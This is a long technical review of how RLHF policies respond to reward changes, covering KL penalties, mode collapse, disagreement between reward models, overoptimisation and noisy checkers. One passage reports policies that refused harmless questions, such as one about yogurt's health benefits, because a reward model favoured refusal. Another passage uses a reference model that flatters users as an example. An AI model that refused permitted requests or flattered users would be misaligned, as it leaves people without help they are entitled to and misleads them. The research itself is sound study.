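Mode collapse is the loss of variety when a policy concentrates on a few of the good responses it could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that a KL penalty prevents this, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Both papers are right about the formula, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, which would practically never be sampled.

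This kind of collapse makes the policy nearly certain to produce one response even when the difference in reward is small. It also makes the policy sensitive to the reward model, because if retraining reverses the gap of 0.1, the optimal policy collapses onto the other response.

Changing β alone can also change which responses the policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two groups of good responses, with rewards of 1.00 and 0.75. The reference model was about 6.7 times as likely to give a response from the lower-reward group as from the higher-reward group. The log-odds equation predicts that the two groups become equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the policy switched to favouring the higher-reward group as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Multiplying all the rewards by 1.5 while keeping β at 0.15 would cause the same switch.

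When correct answers all earn exactly the same reward, lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the proportions among the correct ones. If the reference model gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy at every β. The policy may therefore look collapsed even though the imbalance comes from the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a real language model by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with a reward of 1 for both answers. Across a range of values of β and several seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The formula explains why 1 stayed more likely than 2 in those runs, but not why 2 disappeared, and even less why some runs settled on 2. Those outcomes must come from the training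 process, since the optimal policy would have kept the starting model's proportions of 1s and 2s.

Their remedy changes the reward. In each batch they pick an anchor z, the response that the reference model finds most likely among those with a reward above some threshold. Every response y above the threshold then receives

r(z) + β( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) ).

The adjustment cancels the reference model's preferences, so the optimal policy gives all the good responses equal probability. In many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task, the model learned to produce both numbers about equally often. The method should also make the policy less sensitive to small reward changes, because reward differences among responses above the threshold no longer affect it. But the threshold creates a new jump, since a response just below it keeps its original reward and a slight increase can move it into the favoured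 group.

### Why trained policies can be less stable than the formula

The smoothing depends on the KL penalty, which some developers set very low or leave out. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used β = 0.001, and that DAPO, a popular training algorithm from the same year, has no KL term. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.005 turns an even split into 99.3 percent against 0.7, and without a KL term there is no smoothing.

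Huang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger penalty would help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was about to decline, then continued training with that version as the reference model. Without a penalty, the score fell at once. Penalty coefficients (β) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, the score held steady, but the model stopped improving. The experiment concerns overoptimisation, not sensitivity to the reward, but it suggests that no β in this range would have allowed both steady training and further progress.

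GRPO weakens the protection in another way, because it rescales the rewards but not the KL term. When every answer in a group is correct, rescaling can turn a tie-breaking bonus of 0.001 into a reward gap of about 2, far larger than any usual β. The penalty would have smoothed out the original gap but has little effect on the rescaled one.

Even the stated β can be misleading, because many programs do not optimise the intended penalty. The exact KL divergence is an average over every possible response, so software estimates it from the responses the policy samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that an estimate can be correct on average while its gradient, which training uses to update the model, is wrong. One method adds log(π/π₀) for each sampled token directly to the training loss. The average gradient of that term is zero, so it adds noise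 but no penalty, whatever the value of β. In their tests on mathematics problems, this method made several runs unstable, and another version made training collapse, at least partly, at every β they tried.

GRPO's version trained stably, but Shah and colleagues found that it penalises a different quantity, the forward KL divergence at each token. The usual penalty is high when the policy gives responses that the reference model would rarely give. Forward KL is high when the policy drops responses that the reference model would often give. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy for a forward KL penalty on whole responses:

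π(y) = β π₀(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. This slope is gentler. In the two-response example at β = 0.02, the first response would go from 91 to 9 percent, compared with 99.3 to 0.7 percent under the usual penalty. At β = 0.001 it would still go from 99.5 to 0.5 percent. GRPO applies its penalty token by token, so these figures are only a rough guide to its behaviour.

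#### Limited models and unfinished training

The formula assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, and the best of those may be very different from π*. Dymetman demonstrated this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it earns a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy's last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot check whether the last token matches the first. Dymetman trained it with exact gradients, without sampling, from eight randomly generated starting models.

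According to the formula, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 should be almost identical to the starting model with the wrong answers removed. The trained policies produced correct sequences 99.6 percent of the time, but their average total variation distance from the optimal policy was 0.70. The best policy of this limited kind Dymetman could find had an average distance of 0.36. In the case Dymetman describes in detail, the policy at β = 0.2 put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, which are easy to produce without remembering the first token. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on one of them, 000.

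When β is small, a gain in correctness outweighs almost any loss of variety, and the easiest way for a limited model to be correct is to memorise a few answers. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and large language models are far more flexible than this toy model. The experiment also did not perturb the reward, but 111 and 222 would have earned the same reward as 000, so a small bonus for one of them might have changed which sequence the model came to favour.

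A more flexible model only partly solved the problem. When Dymetman let the policy look at both earlier tokens, it could represent the ideal distribution, but training at small β still collapsed. Early in training, the push towards correct answers was so strong that the policy concentrated on a few of them before it got near the optimum. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Two runs with the same reward and final β can therefore produce different policies if they reach that β differently.

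Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this concentration builds up. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. For a simple policy that follows the exact gradient of average reward, they prove that

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

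Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, and the policy is wrong the rest of the time. Both answers score 0.5 above the average reward, but the right-hand side is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05, so the ratio of the more common answer to the other grows even though their rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises average reward, but their equation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. The drift in their equation also slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the correct answers then score barely above the average.

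Their experiments suggest that ordinary regularisation is often too weak to stop the drift. In one, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarded endpoints, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. If an entropy bonus had spread the policy evenly over all 42 paths, the agent would have reached the first endpoint 83 percent of the time. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, it reached that endpoint nearly 100 percent of the time, although it had found both early in training. They also used GRPO with a KL penalty to train language models on puzzles that have many valid solutions. The models found 16 percent of them in causal inference, 32 percent in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and 10 percent in a logic task.

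Sinha and colleagues correct the drift by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group of samples. With this correction, the three figures rose to 44, 90 and 61 percent. In theory, the corrected training settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, so small changes in the rewards have little effect. For rewards of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.20, the policy would give the responses about 45, 45 and 9 percent of the time, and a bonus of 0.001 would hardly change those percentages. The drawback is that the policy would give the third response 9 percent of the time even though it is bad. A KL penalty could alter these proportions.

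### What a stronger penalty costs

A larger β makes the policy less sensitive to every difference in reward, including the difference between right and wrong answers. For pass/fail rewards, Dymetman derives the value of β at which the optimal policy reaches a chosen success rate. If the reference model is correct with probability q and the target is a success rate of μ, then

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − q)/q ).

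The table shows the result for a target of 90 percent and the largest shift in behaviour that a reward change of ε = 0.1 could then cause.

| Reference model's success rate | β needed for 90% | Largest total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 0.22 |
| 0.01% | 0.088 | 0.52 |

A policy can be both accurate and fairly stable on easy problems, but hard problems need a smaller β, which makes the slope steeper. A training recipe normally uses one β for all its prompts. If developers chose β = 1 for stability, a model that starts at 10 percent correct would reach only 23 percent at the optimum.

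Experiments show a similar drawback. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1, and lower values gave higher scores under both stable ways of applying the penalty. Computing the penalty's gradient correctly can recover some of the lost performance. At β = 0.05, the version with the correct gradient scored an average of 6 percent higher than GRPO's version on mathematics and 19 percent higher on science questions, in relative terms. A light penalty can even improve training. When the model that generated responses lagged several updates behind the model in training, a penalty of 0.005 stabilised runs that were unstable without one.

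A strong penalty also preserves the reference model's flaws. Suppose the reference model flatters the user nine times as often as it gives a plain answer. If the reward model scores both equally, the optimal policy flatters 90 percent of the time at any β. To reach an even split, plain answers need a reward advantage of β log 9, or about 2.2β, which is 0.22 when β is 0.1 and 2.2 when β is 1. The same is true of rare but correct solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that training never raises their share relative to common solutions with the same reward, so a method the reference model almost never uses stays rare.

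The penalty also makes deliberate tie-breakers harder to use. Any bonus for JSON would break a tie with prose if there were no penalty, but with one, moving the policy from an even split to 99 percent JSON takes a bonus of about 4.6β. At β = 0.02 that is 0.09, well below the reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 1 it is 4.6, so a wrong answer in JSON would score higher than a correct one in prose.

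## How much do reward models trained on the same preferences disagree, and does it reach the policy?

Retraining a reward model on the same preferences is the most ordinary way to change the reward. The retrained models perform almost equally well on test data, but they often give their highest scores to different responses. They disagree more as the policy's responses become less like those the annotators compared. Training a policy with different reward models can therefore lead to different behaviour, although few experiments separate this effect from ordinary variation between policy runs.

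### Similar accuracy, different favourites

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this disagreement in 2023. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. For two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human preference pairs. For the third, they learned from labelled examples to judge whether a news summary was consistent with the article.

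The 25 largest reward models ranked 71.4 percent of held-out summary pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For pairs of assistant responses, the average was 69.2 percent and the standard deviation was 0.6 points. Accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to choose one model over another. Accuracy can be this stable even when the reward models visibly differ. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) tested a newer method that turns preference data into written grading criteria for a language model to apply. Five runs with different samples of preference pairs produced different criteria each time, yet benchmark accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

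The differences between the T5 reward models appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-n selection. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

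Reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed 43 percent of the time on which of 16 summaries to choose. Larger models did not agree more often. When the models had different pretraining seeds and chose among 64 summaries, the smallest agreed 30 percent of the time and the largest 26 percent.

Two reward models can pick different summaries that are equally good, so the team also had the reward models score each other's picks. A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the reward model that picked it, 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under those with different pretraining seeds. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 89 percent as large under reward models that shared the pretraining seed and 76 percent as large under those that did not.

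### How optimisation widens the disagreement

A reward model's score is partly shared with other reward models and partly an error specific to that model. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore favours both good responses and ones the model overrates. The more responses there are to choose from, the larger the error in the winning score tends to be.

When two reward models' scores follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and correlation ρ, an output selected using the first model that scores G above average under it should score ρG above average under the second. The T5 results fit this well. The improvement under a reward model with a different pretraining seed was about 76 percent of the improvement under the model used for selection, whether there were 2, 16 or 64 summaries to choose from. The gap between the two scores grew from 0.15 to 0.53, but the second model's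 score kept rising too, so disagreement made best-of-n selection less effective but not harmful.

Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it changes which responses the policy produces. Once the policy moves beyond the kinds of responses that annotators compared, the reward models have to extrapolate, and ρ can fall. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during training and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement declined as training went on, most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset and used only one of them to train a policy. Both scores improved, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

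If agreement falls far enough, further training raises the reward-model score but makes the responses worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistant policies against single reward models, then scored the responses with a larger T5 reward model fine-tuned on the same preference data. The table shows the larger model's average scores.

| KL penalty (β) | Trained on a 220-million-parameter reward model | Trained on a 3-billion-parameter reward model |
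|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 2.32 |

With the small reward model, lowering the penalty coefficient β below 0.1 made the policy worse. With the large one, the score kept rising as β fell to 0.025, then dropped slightly to 2.25 at 0.01. The judge was larger than the reward models used in training, so the decline reflects differences in both size and seed.

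The clearest evidence of how the policies' behavior differed is their use of lists. In the assistant data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. The team then trained policies on five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and under three of them the share of lists rose to roughly 50 percent. The reward model's seed therefore seems to have influenced whether the policy learned to write lists much more often. But this comparison uses one training run per reward model, so some of the difference may come from chance in policy training. A related workshop paper by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, concludes that the reward model's pretraining seed heavily influences the policy.

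Reward models can agree and still be wrong. In the summarisation task, responses grew far longer under all five reward models than the summaries that annotators had preferred. Retraining the reward model would not have exposed this error, and averaging the five did not remove it.

### What counts as an independent reward model?

Estimates of disagreement depend on how much of the training the researchers repeat. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) again compare ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. They find about as much disagreement as in their 2024 paper.

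These reward models, which the paper calls independently trained, differ only in their output layers (heads). The team partly trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network, and trained only the ten heads, with 2,048 weights each. Training a head on frozen features is a logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution, so ten heads trained for long enough on the same data should converge. The team trained these for half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so much of their disagreement may be left over from their random initial weights. The figures could overstate how much the preferences leave the reward undetermined, and they also exclude the variation from retraining the whole network.

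*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which also puts several heads on a frozen language model, adds a training term for each issue. One keeps scores centred on zero, so that constant shifts do not count as disagreement. The other holds each head near its random initial weights, because the heads might otherwise converge on the same solution. How much the heads differ therefore depends partly on how strongly the developers enforce diversity.

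Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with standard reinforcement learning. When a larger reward model scored the resulting policies, an estimated 29 percent did worse than the reference model. All 80 policies trained on the same reward, the average of the ten heads, so the spread in their scores shows how much policy training varied and doesn't measure the effect of changing the reward model.

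A simulation in the same paper addresses the reward model more directly. It adds random errors to the known true rewards of three responses. The least rewarding response has the most uncertain estimate, so it sometimes looks like the best. Over 1,000 draws of the errors, 39 percent of the resulting policies earned less true reward than an even split among the three responses. This shows that errors in a reward model can reach the policy, but the 39 percent depends on the error sizes Banerjee and colleagues chose.

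### Evidence from 2026

Developers often switch to a newer base model when they retrain a reward model, and this can systematically change the reward model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. One developer had trained both a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

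The pattern extended beyond this pair. Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The effect was medium-sized. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to these words before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

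This supports the T5 finding that pretraining matters more than the fine-tuning seed, and extends it to more recent models. It also fits the account of underspecification, because few preference pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward model's ranking of the two comes mostly from its base model. But one-word answers are an unusual test, and a high score for "Freedom" is only indirect evidence about how a policy would write a full response.

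*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained policies on a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness, then scored them with reward models not used in training. When harmlessness had a high weight, the policies refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals a positive score, while the one held back for evaluation gave them a negative score. The refusals appeared with every training method the paper compared, so they came from the reward model rather than the algorithm. A policy trained on the second reward model would not have had this incentive to refuse. The two reward models may differ in much more than their seeds, though, so the example shows how much a disagreement between reward models can affect behaviour, but not how often retraining causes such a disagreement.

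### Disputed pairs and rounding errors

Some disagreement between reward models begins with disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators favoured opposite responses, at least one of them more than slightly, on 39 percent of pairs in the first dataset and 24 percent in the second. Mistakes explained only a minority of these disputes. In a sample checked by hand, the most common cause was response length, contributing to 38 percent of the disputes from the first dataset and 44 percent from the second. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common causes.

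Developers usually reduce such judgments to a majority vote, so the label depends on who was on the panel. If 60 percent of annotators would prefer response A to response B, a panel of three will still choose B about 35 percent of the time, and two separate panels will disagree on about 46 percent of such pairs.

The trained reward model's scores then don't show how close the vote was. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined labels. They compared close and clear votes by the average gap in score between the response the model favoured and the other one.

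| Annotators' judgments | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a preferred response | 1.57 |
| Favoured opposite responses | 1.22 |
| Strongly favoured opposite responses | 1.34 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

A policy would therefore be trained nearly as strongly toward one answer on a disputed question as on a settled one, and a different panel of annotators might have favored the opposite answer. Zhang and colleagues found that training on every annotator's label instead of the combined one made the reward gaps smaller overall, but the reward models still did not distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

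A reward model can give different results even without being retrained. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the benchmark's maintainers investigate a user's report that one reward model agreed with the labels on 42.9% of test pairs when the software processed one example at a time, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. The number of correctly ranked pairs changed by about 50, although the weights and the 985 test prompts stayed the same.

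The case was extreme because the reward model did worse than chance on this test and the user had run it with the wrong prompt format. With the right format and two changes to how the software prepared the text, its results stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 for batch sizes from 1 to 20. A much stronger reward model ranged from 0.764 to 0.776. The maintainers regard an error of 1 to 3 percent as unavoidable with current software, because small numerical differences change the scores slightly. They expect reward models with a small average margin between chosen and rejected responses to be the most sensitive, since a little noise can reverse a close pair. The average margin was 2.6 points for the strong model and about −0.1 for the one in the report.

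Rounding errors of this size would rarely matter in training when the policy's responses differ clearly in quality. They could matter more with GRPO when all the responses in a group score almost the same, because GRPO's rescaling would also enlarge the errors.

### Why accuracy does not predict the trained policy

A reward model influences training through the differences it assigns to the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues measure these with the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over responses that the policy gives to a prompt. If y and y′ are two responses sampled independently from the policy, then

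reward variance = ½ E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ].

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Both rank the responses identically, so they are equally accurate, but the first has 2,500 times the reward variance of the second.

Razin and colleagues' proof that nearly equal scores slow training also gives a minimum time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. In the example, the minimum time is almost 14 times as long for the second reward model. This is because the gradient shrinks along with the variance, and the proof shows that the gradient cannot recover quickly. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training.

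To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of six reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model to represent the true reward. Five learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other language models. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had deliberately compressed its scores. The table shows four of the six reward models.

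| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy on other models' responses, which is close to what ordinary benchmarks measure, had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

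Much of the negative correlation comes from the artificial sixth reward model, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship changes with the set of reward models. Accuracy still helped: policies trained with more accurate reward models reached a given improvement while departing less from the reference model, and longer training with less accurate ones could stop improving the true reward or even reduce it. In best-of-n selection, the distances between scores do not matter, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

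Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models and found that the most effective reward model changed with the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every language model. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

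No two of these reward models differed only in seed, so we don't know how much retraining alone changes the reward variance. But a developer who replaces a reward model with another of equal accuracy cannot assume that training will make as much progress in the same number of steps.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If reward models disagree because the policy has moved beyond the preference data, a natural remedy is to collect preferences on the policy's current responses. In iterated RLHF, annotators compare the latest policy's responses, and developers use the comparisons to retrain the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds, with eight seeds for nearly every method. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A reward model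 with 7 billion parameters replaced the human annotators, so its score counted as the true reward.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved far from the reference model, eventually falling below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance if the policy restarted from the reference model each round. Retraining the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data or a fixed-size sample. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

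The distributions of the two reward models' scores show why the problem remained. In every round, the retrained reward model matched the true reward well while the policy stayed near the newly labelled responses, but the mismatch grew again when training moved the policy past them. Each round of data widens the range of responses that the reward model scores reliably, but the policy can still move outside that range.

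Wolf and colleagues also found that a bad early reward model can keep harming a policy after the reward model improves. When they continued training the previous round's policy instead of starting afresh, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Better reward models did not repair the policy, partly because its responses were no longer varied enough for it to find others. Starting from a blend of the policy's earlier and later weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover. Two policies trained on the same final reward model can therefore differ because of earlier reward models.

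### Training a new policy on an old reward model

Developers can also keep the reward model and replace the policy, but older experiments outside language modelling show that this can fail badly. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) first trained a reward model and a policy together on simulated control tasks, using the policy's behaviour for the comparisons. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from random initial weights.

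In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body learns to run. For each setting, the team trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each reward model. When the original policy received more training between comparisons, it ran better, but the new policies did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy supplied comparisons almost entirely between good runs, which left the reward model with little information about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with.

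The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler task, where an agent moves through two rooms joined by a doorway and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. The reward model's scores there were largely arbitrary, and sometimes higher than any score in the inner room. Across 20 seeds, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned almost nothing. The original policies performed well throughout, so their performance could not have predicted these failures.

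Language models should be less exposed to this, because a new policy normally starts from a capable reference model instead of random weights. The risk returns if the new reference model writes differently from the one whose responses the annotators compared. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own tended to cause overoptimisation.

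The failure can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct flawed reward functions, then used different seeds to train new policies on the corrected functions. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than were used during the correction, so the researchers advise keeping the number of steps the same.

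## What happens when experimenters perturb the reward on purpose?

Retraining a reward model changes many scores at once, in ways that nobody chose. Experimenters can instead change the reward deliberately and observe how the policy responds. Policies often learn well from rewards that are wrong 40 percent of the time, but even rare errors can ruin a policy if they consistently favour one habit. Xu ran the most direct test of a slight change to a reward model and found large effects, but could not rule out chance.

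### Three runs of a large model

Xu trained three policies by fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general requests, and each class had its own reward model.

| Policy | Safety reward model | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | Original | All |
| Model-2 | Slightly modified | All |
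| Model-3 | Original | About 200 removed |

Annotators had struggled to classify the removed prompts as unsafe or normal. Xu then tested the policies on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. Xu reports "significant and widespread performance shifts" between Model-1 and Model-2, and another large difference between Model-1 and Model-3. Xu concludes that the final policy is extremely sensitive to both the rewards and the data.

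The training settings make such sensitivity plausible. Xu used a KL penalty of only 0.001 and rescaled the rewards within each group of eight responses, so neither the penalty nor the scale of the rewards would have reduced the effect of a small change by much.

But the experiment does not establish how sensitive the policy was to the change in reward. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but does not report how far any score moved or how many rankings changed, so we can't compare the size of the change with the shift in behaviour. Xu also describes only one policy for each condition. The appendix lists the training settings but no seeds or repeated runs, and two policies trained on the same reward would also have differed somewhat. Xu found comparable training curves and final performance with a second training framework, which is some evidence against very large random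 swings, but gives no figures and does not specify which of the three policies the comparison covered.

Model-3 is also a poor test of the theory. Removing a prompt does not change the reward of any response to the remaining prompts, so the optimal policy for those prompts stays the same. Xu suggests that the ambiguous prompts affected how the model learned to weight its rewards, but the theorems assume these weights are fixed. A simpler possibility is that training on different prompts, in different batches, led to a different policy.

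Xu is more cautious about a related experiment by Liang and colleagues, who trained models on mixtures of datasets. Leaving out a single dataset, such as ScienceQA, caused large changes in performance on several tests. Xu calls this only suggestive evidence, because removing a whole dataset may not be a small change.

### How small is a length penalty?

The length penalty that Xu cites as a successful tie-breaker is a much better documented change to a reward. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for 700 steps, drawing each target length at random from 100 to 4,000 tokens. The model's average output length was within about 3 percent of the target on mathematics problems, but the error was 20 to 40 percent on other subjects. Accuracy was about 1 percent lower than for the same model trained without length targets.

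With a penalty of 0.0003 per token, missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A policy that always wrote 2,050 tokens, the middle of the range, would miss by 975 tokens on average and lose about 0.29 per response. The largest possible miss, 3,900 tokens, lowers the reward by 1.17, which is more than the reward for a correct answer, so this is a big perturbation when measured by the largest change to any response's reward.

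A much smaller weight on the length penalty might still have worked, because Aggarwal and Welleck trained with GRPO, whose rescaling cancels the weight when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong. In those groups, a weight of 0.000003 would push the model towards the target length about as hard as 0.0003 does, but it would have almost no influence in groups with both right and wrong answers. Whether a tiny penalty can control length therefore depends on how often the model's answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong.

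Other developers have used the method successfully. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a different reasoning model with the same form of penalty for about 300 steps so that it could control the length of its output.

### When errors only slow learning

A checker that makes mistakes also perturbs the reward. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked when such mistakes merely slow training and when they reverse it. Their answer depends on a single number,

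J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

If a checker accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.5. Correct answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.3. GRPO's rescaling divides this difference by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is J/σ. Rad and colleagues use this to derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes in a simplified model of training:

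rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the policy improves. The table applies this to a checker that flips its verdict at random.

| Verdicts flipped | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | Learns at normal speed |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | Learns slowly |
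| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | Drifts without improving |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | −0.2 | Gets worse |

As long as J is above zero and the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start, the wrong answers eventually disappear, though this can take a long time. With a perfect checker, the error rate p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so training must run about 3.2 times as long to cut p tenfold. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, p shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and training must run ten times as long for the same reduction.

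Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while corrupting the test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that at J = 0.3 the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. The lower scores are consistent with noise slowing learning, but the runs had a fixed length, so they can't confirm that the policies trained with noise would eventually have caught up.

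With a KL penalty, runs with random reward errors would not catch up. The errors shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising β to β/J. In the earlier example, where the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.228 is right 90 percent of the time. If J falls to 0.5, the optimal policy at the same β is right only 50 percent of the time. Gupta and Joshi give a similar explanation for why some studies find large permanent losses from random errors. In one of those studies, which combined a KL penalty with a fixed training length, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting.

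### Training on flipped rewards

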